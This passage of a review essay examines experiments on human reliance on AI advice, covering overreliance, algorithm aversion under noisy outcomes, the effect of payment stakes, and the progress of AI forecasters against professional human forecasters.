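| Everyday scenarios | 26.7% | 36.6% | 10.6% |

*Share of choices that gave up the sure benefit.*

The scenarios support the claim that a prediction can change what people choose. They also show that this effect is not special to AI, since the human expert had a larger effect than the AI. The money game could easily suggest otherwise because it had no human predictor.

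The fall from over 40% to 26.7% can't be attributed to realism alone, because the scenarios are also hypothetical, no money depended on the answers, and the comparison condition is different. The gap between the AI and comparison conditions is 16 points in the scenarios, close to the 15 points in the first money game but well below the 27–30 points in the second.

These experiments measure how predictions influence people's choices, not how people use advice. The AI recommended nothing, and participants never saw its prediction before they chose, so weight of advice can't be calculated. A fourth experiment revealed the prediction after each of five rounds, which was still too late for participants to use it as advice for that round. Where the AI always predicted that people would take both boxes, 30.6% still took only Box B in the last round, although this choice paid nothing every time.

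Naito and Shirado acknowledge that they left out social norms, strategic interaction and cultural context. They consider this simplicity a strength because the influence appears without any of these. They are right if the claim is only that the influence exists, but their data can't establish how often it would change someone's decision about a job interview.

### What participants can't do

In most of these experiments, participants receive an answer to a question that the researcher chose and worded. Outside the laboratory, people have to decide whether to ask at all, which the city-manager game partly captured with its access codes, and then what to ask. Someone wondering about Tesla's deliveries could request a probability, a list of things that might disrupt production, or a criticism of her own estimate, and each would help her in a different way. People who ask better questions get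 better advice, but showing everyone the same fixed text removes this difference between them.

Participants also had little way to check the AI's answers. Bo and colleagues asked them not to consult outside sources, and they couldn't ask the AI to explain a doubtful step. The disclaimer in the experiment told people to "verify this information", but they could only reread and think again. The experiment therefore measures the disclaimer's effect as a warning and leaves out any benefit from actual verification. The researchers had also looked for tasks that people couldn't easily solve with a search engine. This helps ensure that participants' first answers are their own, but it excludes many questions that people could settle by checking.

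An AI forecast today may come with a good deal of information that a user can check. For *Programming Prescience*, Dhawka, Wilson and Head (2026) interviewed 15 builders of prize-winning forecasting bots. The bots all began by searching for background information, and they publish a rationale with each forecast. One builder described a bot that put 90% on the answer "29 cities" after loading an image of the relevant website and counting 29 dots on it. A user could count the dots herself, but a participant in an experiment who sees only "90%" has to judge the forecaster by its reputation.

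Much of the AI's reputation comes from outside the experiment. About half of Bo and colleagues' participants used AI chatbots daily or weekly, so they arrived with some idea of how often a chatbot is right. On the LSAT questions, the prepared advice was right only half the time. A person who accepted a wrong answer because chatbots had helped her before counts as overreliant, even if following their advice is sensible in her daily life.

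Beliefs about an AI carry over from one use to another. In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who ended one task with a belief in the AI's accuracy that was ten points higher started the next task about three points higher. General optimism about AI could produce some of this correlation. However, the researchers balanced the order of the tasks, and the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next starting belief when they left participants' own ratings out of the analysis. How much this affects behavior is less clear. Bo and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users thought more highly of the advice but did not rely on it differently.

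When researchers write the AI's wrong answers, they also decide how easy the mistakes are to spot. In one nutrition experiment, a simulated AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and participants could spot the error by comparing the pictures. A wrong forecast, however, may contain no visible error. The discrimination loss from the previous section, which measures how well people recognize when they should follow the AI, therefore partly reflects the researchers' choice of mistakes.

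Finally, these experiments need tasks with correct answers, but many people consult AI about questions that have none. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that real use consists mostly of open-ended questions and of tasks such as writing and coding. Biswas and colleagues also leave subjective questions to future work, but they argue that their set-up resembles the use of coding assistants, because programmers quickly see whether code runs and can accept or reject a suggestion with one action. The comparison is fair with respect to feedback, but a programmer can read a suggestion before accepting it. The participants in this study had to choose whether to let the AI answer and, as the researchers describe the procedure, saw its answer only afterward.

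### Testing the design itself

These omissions matter little unless they change how people behave. A few experiments have examined whether a study's design changes its results.

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, ran two online experiments with the same 24 photographs of meals. In the first, 183 people predicted what a simulated AI would decide about each meal's fat content. This is a proxy task, because participants judge the AI instead of the meal. In the second, 102 other people judged the fat content themselves, 65 of them with the AI's recommendation and an explanation. Explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients the AI had recognized.

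People's preferences reversed between the two experiments. Among those predicting the AI's decision, 58% had more trust in the AI that showed similar meals, and 62% preferred it. Among those deciding about the meal, 65% had more trust in the AI that listed ingredients, and 63% preferred it.

The proxy task also failed to reveal a difference in performance between the two types of explanation. Its participants predicted the AI's decision correctly 64% of the time with either type. When people made their own decisions about the meals and the AI was wrong, they were right 63% of the time if the explanation showed similar meals, but only 48% of the time if it listed ingredients. They still preferred the ingredient lists. The proxy group preferred the similar meals, but its accuracy did not show that they were more useful for catching errors.

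Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains the difference. To predict what an AI will decide, a person has to study its explanation, while someone judging a meal can skip it. They also had 11 people make the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar meals, as the proxy group had. This result fits their account, since talking through a decision also forces attention, but 11 people are too few to establish it.

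The two main experiments had separate participants, who were not randomly assigned between the tasks, and paid $2 in one and $5 in the other. Chance is an unlikely explanation for the reversal, because the researchers repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results. However, the reversal was in trust and preference, and the researchers did not compare how far people followed advice in the two tasks. Even the "actual" decisions were about photographs, with a scripted AI that was right 75% of the time.

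The number of questions could also affect reliance. Experiments often ask 20 to 50 in a row, and tired participants may stop thinking and accept whatever the AI says. Zhang, Tong and colleagues, in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (2023), tested this with 47 people, who read 50 short biographies and picked each person's occupation from five options. An AI prediction appeared above each biography, and one prediction in every block of five was wrong. Among people who did all 50 in one sitting, the fitted share who accepted the wrong prediction rose from a little under half in the first block to about 60% in the last. They also spent less time on each biography as they went on.

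The other participants received the blocks one at a time, at least an hour apart. If fatigue caused the rise, they should have overrelied less, but a comparison of individual participants showed no significant difference. A regression over the blocks even showed more overreliance in the short sessions, mainly among people who saw explanations of the predictions. That regression uses forty averages from the same 47 people, so it deserves little weight. Several participants complained about the number of sessions, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that the breaks did not make the work less tiring. They leave open whether long experiments cause the increase or whether people come to trust an AI more over time in any setting. Either way, an average over 50 questions may not reflect how someone treats the first one.

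Asking participants for an answer before showing them the advice could also shape the result. Bo and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that crowd workers have no stake in the questions and may copy advice that appears right away. That would make overreliance look more common than it is among people who care about the answer. They intend the design to resemble a student who attempts a problem and then checks it with a chatbot.

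This is an argument rather than a finding, because every participant answered first, with no comparison group. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people performed best when they had to decide before seeing the advice, but Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Bo and colleagues concede that answering first itself encourages people to think, and they expect many users to go straight to the AI. Their results therefore apply better to students who try a question first than to those who paste it into the AI.

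The same participants responded to advice differently depending on the task. The table shows how often they followed advice that would have improved their answer and how often they resisted advice that would not have. In the jar task, participants counted as following the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway toward it.

| Presentation of the advice | LSAT: followed good advice | LSAT: resisted bad advice | Jars: followed good advice | Jars: resisted bad advice |
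|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% | 80% | 39% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 74% | 47% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 80% | 42% |
| Without the final answer | 58% | 63% | 45% | 55% |

A researcher who tested only the LSAT questions might recommend the disclaimer. On those questions, it raised the ratio of good advice followed to bad advice followed from 1.17 to 1.62, the only significant improvement in that ratio in the experiment. It had no significant effect on the ratio with the jars. The LSAT result has a p-value of 0.04 and is one of many comparisons, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

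In the jar task, the measured rate of reliance also depends heavily on how reliance is defined. People relied on the advice in 79.7% of cases if any movement toward it counts, 60.7% if they have to move more than halfway, and 32.7% if they have to adopt it almost completely.

### When the AI gets better

A fixed accuracy level represents some AI system at some moment, and AI forecasting has improved quickly. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments that compare a team of its professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports the bot team's score against the professionals, where 0 means that both did equally well:

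| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was large and statistically significant in the first half of 2025, but by the summer of 2026 it had almost vanished and was far from significant (p = 0.935). This doesn't prove that the teams are equally good, and four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

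A second comparison had a similar result. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its benchmark for AI forecasting. The institute defined parity as statistically indistinguishable performance. The essay's author has an interest in the matter because he works with a company that builds AI forecasters, but he had argued the opposite a year earlier.

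As the AI improves, a forecaster who keeps using its advice in the same way can go from overreliance to underreliance. In the previous section's example with independent errors, moving halfway to the advice was overreliance when the AI's errors were typically twice as large as the forecaster's, and underreliance when they were half as large. Most participants in reliance experiments are not professional forecasters, so an AI that matches the professionals is presumably much more accurate than they are. An older experiment that found overreliance on a weak AI forecaster is poor grounds for telling people to discount a current one.

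Updating the accuracy figure only partly solves the problem, because accuracy varies between AI forecasters and between kinds of question. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, far below the top ten. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that some researchers thought AI was still worse than the best human forecasters at conditional forecasts, which estimate how one event would change the chance of another. A manager choosing between two policies needs a conditional forecast, and she could overrely on an AI with an excellent record on ordinary questions.

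More accurate AI also makes overreliance harder to study. Zhang and colleagues needed 50 questions to show each participant ten wrong predictions. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, they would need about 200. Researchers can keep the AI's accuracy low to avoid this, but people who see a mistake in one of every five answers may stay more alert than people who see one in every twenty.

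## Domains where outcomes are hard to predict

How often an AI makes mistakes depends on the domain as well as on the AI. Some uncertainty is epistemic, which means that more knowledge would remove it. For example, someone who doesn't know the capital of California can look it up. A coin toss involves aleatory, or irreducible, uncertainty, because no forecaster could predict the result from the information available.

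Most events are uncertain partly because people lack knowledge and partly because of chance, and people's impression of the mix can shift. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 75 basketball fans how likely the Chicago Bulls were to beat the Detroit Pistons on 21 March. Fans who read only about that game said 72% on average. The average was 63% among those who read that the teams would play on three dates, presumably because the list reminded them that results vary from game to game. A researcher's wording can therefore change participants' first answers, and so how far those answers are from the advice.

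Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on who has which information. In *Balancing the Unknown* (Holstein, Böcking and colleagues, 2025), people estimated house prices from the number of bedrooms and bathrooms, the living space and the local household income. No matter how many sales an AI is trained on, it can't predict from these four facts what a buyer will pay for an unusual feature of one house. Adding that feature to the data would make part of the noise predictable.

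### What a miss reveals about the advice

In a predictable domain, one mistake is strong evidence against an advisor. Suppose an advisor is equally likely to be an expert or someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random. If experts are right 99% of the time, a single wrong answer lowers the probability that this advisor is an expert from 50% to 2%. In a noisy domain where even the best expert is right only 60% of the time, the same wrong answer lowers it only to 44%. An 80% chance of telling this expert from a guesser at the usual 5% significance level would require about 200 questions.

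People may not allow for the difficulty of a task when they judge an AI tool's errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each of which paid 50 cents if the tool succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids did not differ significantly between people who saw errors on easy diagrams (23 cents on average) and people who saw them on hard ones (25 cents). The study is only partly relevant to domains where outcomes are hard to predict, because a complex diagram is difficult without being random.

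Noise that nobody can predict also doesn't change how much weight the advice deserves. Take the earlier forecaster, whose errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the AI, whose errors are independent of hers and have one of 10. Now add random variation with variance *N* to the outcome. It affects both forecasts equally, so her mean squared error at a weight of *w* becomes

$$400(1-w)^2 + 100w^2 + N$$

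The best weight is still 0.8, whatever *N* is, so she should rely on the AI as much as before. Without noise, this weight cuts her mean squared error from 400 to 80. If *N* is 10,000, the error falls from 10,400 to 10,080, or only 3%, so she will find it far harder to notice that the AI helps.

Unlike inherent unpredictability, a gap in the AI's own knowledge makes it less accurate relative to the person it advises, which lowers the best weight for her to give its advice. Holstein and colleagues tested whether people respond to this distinction. Their 80 participants received house price ranges from a simulated AI. Half were told that the width of the range reflected "data uncertainty", which is inherent in house prices. The other half were told that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty", because the AI had seen too few similar houses. People whose own estimate lay outside the range gave the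 advice less weight as the range widened, with no significant difference between the two labels. This was sensible under either label, since the researchers also moved the middle of the range further from the true price as they widened it. But the result suggests that people react more to how uncertain an AI is than to why it is uncertain.

### Choosing oneself over the best possible algorithm

Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) argue in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains* that noise itself makes people less willing to use algorithms. They ran nine studies with 4,820 participants. In some, people did forecasting tasks with different levels of uncertainty and chose between their own predictions and an algorithm's. The more predictable tasks included outcomes that followed an equation, and the less predictable ones included random outcomes (Association for Psychological Science,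 *A Cloudy Future*).

The algorithm always used the best possible strategy, so participants could not expect to beat it. Its chance of a perfect forecast fell as uncertainty rose, as any forecaster's would. According to an account by Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers worked, participants became more likely to choose their own predictions as uncertainty rose, even when they recognized that the algorithm was more accurate on average. This goes beyond the finding that people abandon an algorithm after watching it err, since even the best possible algorithm errs in a noisy domain.

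Dietvorst and Bharti explain the result by diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning each additional unit of error bothers people less than the one before. The difference between a perfect forecast and one that is off by 2 feels larger than the difference between forecasts off by 10 and 12. People with this preference will accept some very bad forecasts for a better chance of a near-perfect one. In other studies in the series, participants choosing between two models with the same average performance preferred the one with the better chance of being perfect or nearly so, although it was also more likely to be far off. In another experiment, participants paid more to upgrade to a model that was more likely to be perfect, even though the alternatives offered the same expected earnings.

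### How the preference can favor a worse forecaster

If a person's displeasure equals the square root of a forecast's error, an algorithm that always misses by 4 causes a displeasure of 2. A human forecaster who misses by 0 or 9 with equal chance causes an average displeasure of (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. The person therefore prefers the human forecaster, even though the human's mean error is higher, at 4.5. If the noise disappears and the algorithm never misses, it causes no displeasure, and the person prefers it to a human who still makes occasional mistakes.

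The human's advantage in this example doesn't require an exact square root. If displeasure is the error raised to some power, the human causes less displeasure whenever the power is below about 0.85. At a power of 1, displeasure equals the error, and the algorithm causes less displeasure (4, compared with 4.5 for the human).

But the example gives the human a chance of a perfect forecast that the algorithm lacks, and people often have no such advantage. Suppose an algorithm forecasts demand of 100 units, and demand is 100 in 40% of cases, 90 in 30% and 110 in 30%. A manager who always forecasts 110 instead is exactly right in only 30% of cases and misses by 20 in another 30%. Under the square-root rule, her average displeasure is 2.6, compared with 1.9 for the algorithm's forecast. Diminishing sensitivity gives her a reason to prefer her own forecast only if she thinks she can tell when demand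 will be high.

Participants do seem to have had such beliefs. Chicago Booth reports that average accuracy mattered less to people's choices than their belief that their own predictions were more likely to be perfect. Dietvorst and colleagues' *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* mentions a similar 1986 proposal by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, that people assume algorithms must err but humans can be perfect. The full explanation therefore requires both that people prefer near-perfect answers and that they overestimate their chance of giving one.

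Noise also makes the algorithm's advantage feel smaller. Suppose displeasure is the square root of the error. If the algorithm misses by 0 and the person by 4, the difference in displeasure is 2. If noise raises the misses to 100 and 104, the difference is only about 0.2. The smaller difference can't by itself reverse a preference for the algorithm, but it lets minor considerations decide the choice, such as people's liking for their own opinions.

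Dietvorst and Bharti conclude that people won't start using algorithms in inherently uncertain domains just because the algorithms get better. This is right for noise that no one can remove. But if an algorithm improves because it has new information, some of what used to be noise becomes predictable, and by their own account people should then find the algorithm more attractive.

### Being exactly right when money is at stake

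Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, tested the preference further in 16 studies. In one, 250 people saw how many petals had spots on each of 35 flowers and predicted the number for the next flower. The average was 3.2, the middle value was 4 and the most common value was 5. About 68% predicted 5 or close to it. Predicting 3.2 would have minimized the expected squared error, and predicting 4 would have minimized the expected absolute error. In the two studies that measured numerical skill, participants with higher scores were more likely to choose the most common value.

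These predictions earned no money, but other studies let people choose a forecasting model whose accuracy determined their bonus:

| What the models did | Effect on expected pay | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| One was perfect on eight trials of nine and off by 9 on the other; one was off by 1 on eight and by 8 on the other | None | 87% chose the often perfect model |
| One was perfect on six trials of nine but made larger errors on the rest; one kept squared error low | The often perfect model paid about 6 cents less | 87% chose the often perfect model |
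| One was perfect on two trials of ten and off by 4 or 8 on the rest; one was always off by 1 | None | 92% chose the model that was always off by 1 |

The first two results don't clearly show diminishing sensitivity, because the often perfect model also had the smaller average error in both studies (1.0 against 1.8 in the first and 2.3 against 3.2 in the second). Someone who minds every unit of error equally would have chosen it too. These studies show that people don't share the usual statistical aim of minimizing squared error, even when their pay depends on it. The third result shows that the desire for perfection has limits, since few people accepted frequent large errors in exchange for a few perfect answers.

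Another experiment separates the explanations better because the two models it compares have the same average error. A "number machine" combined three numbers by a fixed rule and then added or subtracted 1 at random. The 501 participants made 20 practice predictions, and after each they saw the correct answer and a model's prediction. One group's model left out the random step, so it was always off by 1. The other group's model included a guess at the random step, so it was off by 0 half the time and by 2 the other half. Both models' predictions earned 90 cents on average.

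Participants then chose whether the model's prediction or their own would determine their bonus. The model that was always off by 1 was chosen by 36%, and the one that was sometimes perfect by 51%. The square-root rule predicts this difference, since it gives an average displeasure of 1 for the first model and 0.71 for the second. Participants' own practice predictions were off by 1.77 on average, so participants who rejected either model could generally expect a smaller bonus.

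Dietvorst suggests that people would use models more if the models matched their preferences. The number machine also shows how this could make forecasts less accurate. The guessing model had no information that the steady model lacked, and its mean squared error was twice as high. A shop that loses a little from small forecasting errors and a great deal from large ones would do worse with the guessing model.

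Each of these choices concerned a single future prediction. Dietvorst notes that people may care more about average accuracy when they choose a method for many predictions at once. A manager who adopts a forecasting system for a whole year might therefore be less drawn to a method that is occasionally perfect than Dietvorst's participants were.

### People who feel lost

But there is also good reason to expect people to rely more on AI when outcomes are hard to predict. A person who has no idea of the answer should welcome help, and Raees and Papangelis cite studies in which people without expertise relied more on AI as tasks became more complex.

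Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested this in three preregistered experiments. They asked 1,500 participants to estimate how many people were in a photograph, then showed them advice labeled as coming from an algorithm or as the average guess of 5,000 people, and let them revise their estimate. In the first experiment, the weight of advice was about 0.15 higher on hard photographs than on easy ones. In all three, difficulty raised the weight by about 0.04 more when the advice was labeled as coming from an algorithm. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier experiments had found no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect.

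Their result is consistent with Dietvorst and Bharti's. A crowded photograph is difficult for a person, but it has a definite answer that an algorithm could get exactly right by counting. In the earlier formula, a harder photograph increases the person's errors. If the standard deviation of those errors rises from 20 to 40 while the AI's stays at 10, the best weight on the AI rises from 0.8 to 0.94. Relying more on the algorithm for difficult photographs is therefore appropriate as long as they aren't equally difficult for the algorithm.

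Stock prices make a harder test because they are noisy and most people know little about them. Takayanagi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, had 121 people read short excerpts about companies and predict whether each share price would rise or fall over three days. Participants then saw an AI's prediction with a stated accuracy of 51% or 80%. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer at these rates:

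| Self-confidence in the first answer | AI described as 51% accurate | AI described as 80% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 39.8% | 44.9% |
| High | 16.0% | 29.8% |

People with low confidence switched to the AI's answer fairly often even when the AI was barely more accurate than a coin flip, so not everyone avoids AI when outcomes are noisy. Someone who is only guessing loses nothing by taking advice that is right 51% of the time, so switching in that case isn't overreliance, though it may look like it.

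The effect of confidence is less certain. Takayanagi and colleagues measured confidence rather than assigning it, so confident answers may differ from hesitant ones in other ways. The way they measured it also creates part of the gap in switching between confident and hesitant people. Participants answered on a slider from −100 (fall) to 100 (rise), and confidence was the distance from zero. If the AI predicts a fall and moves everyone 20 points in that direction, a person at 10 ends up at −10 and counts as having switched, while a person at 80 ends up at 60 and doesn't.

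Someone who feels unable to predict an outcome might also prefer not to answer, but a standard judge-advisor experiment doesn't allow this. In one study in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI withheld judgment at a rate of 36%, and the option of asking an AI nearly eliminated this. When an experiment forces people who would rather not answer to enter a first estimate, they may type a number they don't believe and then replace it with the AI's. Their high weight of advice is weak evidence of how they treat advice when they have an opinion of their own.

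People will probably rely on an AI most when they lack knowledge that it could plausibly have. They are most likely to prefer their own forecasts when noise keeps making the AI's forecasts wrong and they think they have a chance of being exactly right. Both conditions can hold in finance or medicine, where a beginner may copy the AI while a confident amateur ignores it. Their average reliance could be the same as in a domain where everyone relies on the AI moderately.

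### From one level of predictability to another

A study that tests only one level of predictability can show that an effect exists at that level, but not how much people would rely on the same AI in a more or less predictable domain. It may not even show correctly whether reliance would rise or fall. Results from guessing the number of jelly beans in a jar are especially poor evidence about sales forecasts, because a careful person could count the beans.

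The standard for appropriate reliance carries over from a quiet task to a noisy one more easily than findings about behavior do. If the extra noise affects the person and the AI equally and nothing else changes, a best weight of 0.8 on the AI's advice remains 0.8. A weight of 0.6 is therefore underreliance in both tasks, but researchers have to run the noisy task to find out whether participants who gave the advice a weight of 0.6 in the quiet one would still do so.

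To explain a change in reliance, a researcher also has to vary noise separately from what participants know, which the number machine would allow. Increasing the random step from 1 to 3 makes the outcome harder to predict for both the participants and the model, while hiding one of the three input numbers from participants makes it harder only for them. If Dietvorst and Bharti are right, the larger random step should reduce reliance on the model. Hiding an input should increase reliance if Bogert and colleagues' finding extends beyond photographs.

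Another advantage of the number machine is that its designer knows how accurate the best possible forecast is. With real events this limit is usually unknown, so accuracy is hard to interpret. An AI that is right 60% of the time may be close to the limit for short-term share prices but poor at a task that a careful person could get right every time.

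## Decisions with serious consequences

In most of the experiments so far, the worst that could happen to someone who followed bad advice was a smaller bonus. A nurse who accepts a wrong "low risk" rating may lose a patient. Researchers describe this as a difference in stakes, but the word covers at least four variables:

- the person's own payment, which a bad decision may reduce
- harm to someone else, such as the nurse's patient
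- accountability, meaning that the person may have to justify the decision to someone who can blame or punish her
- reversibility, or whether she can still undo the decision once she discovers a mistake

A decision often ranks high on some of these variables and low on others. The nurse earns the same wage whatever she decides, but she can harm a patient, she answers to a supervisor, and some of her mistakes cannot be undone. A private investor who buys a share on an AI's advice risks her own money, but she answers to nobody and can sell the share, though perhaps at a loss.

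A bonus of a few dollars can imitate only the first variable, and only for small sums. It also imitates losses poorly, because participants don't normally leave a study with less money than they brought. To study the other three variables, researchers have to build them into the task, for example by letting a participant's mistakes reduce another person's pay, asking participants to defend their answers to an expert, or letting them change an answer after they learn that it was wrong.

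The four variables may not all change reliance in the same direction. Accountability might make people check an AI's advice more carefully, but it might also make them follow the advice if their employer is more forgiving of a mistake that the official system made too. People have less reason to check advice beforehand when a decision is reversible, at least if they would notice an error before it affected other decisions.

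### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that overreliance is often a choice rather than an unavoidable bias. Accepting an AI's answer takes almost no effort, and on this account people check it when the loss they expect from missing an error is greater than the effort of checking.

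In a simple version of the account, the AI is wrong with probability *q*, an error costs the person *L*, and a check catches a share *d* of the errors. If the effort of checking is worth *c* to her, she should check when

$$q \, d \, L > c$$

Suppose a participant values her time at $12 an hour and a check takes 30 seconds, so each check costs her 10 cents. The AI is wrong 20% of the time, and the check catches every error. Checking gains her 2 cents on average if the bonus for a correct answer is 10 cents, and 20 cents if the bonus is $1, so it is worth doing only when the bonus is above 50 cents. If the AI is wrong only 5% of the time, the bonus has to be above $2. A bonus that makes people check a weak AI may therefore be too small to make them check a better one.

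Whether checking is worthwhile depends as much on the share *d* as on the money. If a check can't catch any errors, *d* is zero and no bonus is large enough to justify checking. A forecaster who doubts an AI's estimate of 20% can look for mistakes in its reasoning, but she can't compare the estimate with an outcome that hasn't happened yet.

### An AI that solves mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a path led to, and a simulated AI suggested one. The AI was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people achieved alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall, so these participants could find the error by following the route instead of solving the whole maze.

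The first study had 340 participants and three sizes of maze. Without the highlighted route, people accepted wrong suggestions more often in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. The account predicts this, since larger mazes take more effort to check. Highlighting the route made no clear difference in the small and medium-sized mazes but reduced overreliance in the largest. Vasconcelos and colleagues had expected it to help in the medium-sized ones too, so the result supports the account only partly.

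In two further studies, the researchers varied how hard the explanation was to follow, for example by replacing the highlighted line with written directions ("left, up, right"). Overreliance fell more when the explanation took less effort to use. They think explanations have so often failed to reduce overreliance in other experiments because using them took too much effort. For example, if someone has to answer a question about a passage, reading the AI's explanation may take as much effort as reading the passage.

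They also varied the payment. Among 114 participants, overreliance fell as the reward for a correct answer rose. This is direct evidence that a person's own payment can affect reliance, but mazes make such an effect especially easy to find. The maze stays on the screen, and anyone who traces the route carefully will know for certain whether the AI is right, so *d* in the formula is close to 1.

### Twenty euros instead of one

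Higher payments had almost no effect in a task that offered no such check. *Enhancing Human-AI Collaboration* (Introzzi, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Milano-Bicocca, reports two experiments in which people watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second. Some of the dots moved in the same direction, and participants had to identify that direction. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and gave a final answer.

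Before participants gave their final answer, the screen showed the stakes. On some trials, an accurate answer won €20 and an inaccurate one lost €10. On others, the amounts were €1 and €0.50. The stakes changed from trial to trial in the first experiment (44 participants) and between blocks of trials in the second (55 participants).

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, first experiment | 0.412 | 0.416 |
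| Weight of advice, second experiment | 0.381 | 0.391 |
| Accurate final answers, first experiment | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| Accurate final answers, second experiment | 54.1% | 55.3% |

None of these differences is significant. People did take the higher stakes seriously. In the first experiment, they spent an average of 4.31 seconds on their final answers when the stakes were high and 3.56 seconds when they were low, and they were slightly less confident in their high-stakes answers. The adviser's accuracy affected how much weight people gave its advice much more than the amount of money at stake did. In the same experiment, participants gave a weight of 0.49 to an adviser that was more accurate than they were and 0.35 to one that was about as accurate.

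Introzzi also calculated the best weight for each trial from what the participant knew about herself and the adviser. With both experiments pooled, participants' weights were significantly closer to the best ones when the stakes were high. But the improvement was less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, too small to visibly affect accuracy.

The cost-benefit account can explain why the extra time had so little effect. The dots had disappeared before the advice arrived, so participants couldn't look again to see who was right. They could only think harder about how much weight to give the advice, and they had already been told how accurate the adviser was.

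The stakes were also smaller than they looked. Pay depended on the average over all the high-stakes trials, so participants did not receive €20 for each accurate answer. The second experiment had 78 high-stakes trials, so correcting one wrong answer was worth €30/78, or about 38 cents, compared with about 2 cents on a low-stakes trial. The high stakes were still 20 times the low ones, but the experiment provides little evidence of what people would do if a single answer could actually cost them €10.

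### How researchers choose the payments

It is often hard to tell how much a decision was worth to a study's participants. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with an AI. Of these, 47 reported both a base payment and a bonus, and 41 reported only a base payment. These figures are approximate because the review's categories add up to slightly more than its stated total. Most researchers set the amount by rule of thumb and did not explain it, though a few referred to the minimum wage or the platform's recommendations.

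A flat payment, which doesn't depend on accuracy, makes overreliance hard to interpret. A participant who wants to earn as much as possible per hour should accept every suggestion and move on to the next study. Many people try to answer well without a bonus, out of interest or pride, but a researcher who finds overreliance under flat pay can't be sure it would persist if mistakes had consequences.

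The form of a bonus matters too. In one study in the review, researchers gave large bonuses only to the two participants who had earned the most virtual money. Participants who copy the same AI as everyone else are unlikely to finish in the top two, so they may have good reason to ignore accurate advice and gamble on a different answer. A fixed sum for each correct answer would not give them that reason. Two studies with the same average bonus could therefore measure different levels of reliance on the same AI.

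Kaur and colleagues offer a template for reporting payments and the reasons for them. They also warn that money, rather than the seriousness of the imagined decision, can become participants' main motive. This is a particular problem when researchers call an experiment "high-stakes" because of its subject. *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) uses the term for a study in which 108 people each answered 20 questions about planning meals for someone with diabetes. When people were right at first and the AI was wrong, they dropped the right answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). That is a lot of overreliance, but we can't tell whether the medical setting made people more careful, because the researchers varied the kind of support people received and not the consequences of a mistake.

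### Admissions officers who barely moved

Professionals often face stakes that a bonus can't reproduce. In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants only played the role of admissions officers. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with actual officers at a selective US university, who were deciding on 19,545 real applications.

The officers saw a score from 1 to 10 beside each application. It came from a model that predicted the chance of admission based on the university's past decisions. The researchers had built two models that were about equally accurate overall, because deliberately showing officers scores from a worse model would have been unethical. The two models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see, so some applicants got the more favorable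 score and others got the less favorable one.

Where the models disagreed, the university admitted about 4.4% of applicants who were shown with the more favorable score and 4.0% of those shown with the less favorable one. The difference of 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33) could easily be due to chance. Larger gaps between the two scores did not consistently produce larger effects.

This shows that officers did not simply follow the score, but the score may still have influenced them moderately. Lee and colleagues say their data exclude effects larger than about one percentage point. Only 4% of applicants get in, so an effect of one percentage point would be a quarter of an applicant's chance of admission.

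The researchers suggest that the effect was small because officers may have given the score little weight, or may have used it but ignored differences of a point or two. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. A small effect need not mean underreliance. The models were trained on the same university's earlier decisions and lacked the recommendation letters, which the officers read. An officer who has studied the whole application may learn little from a prediction of what her own office would probably have done. Nobody can calculate the best weight for the score, because there is no agreed right answer about who deserves a place.

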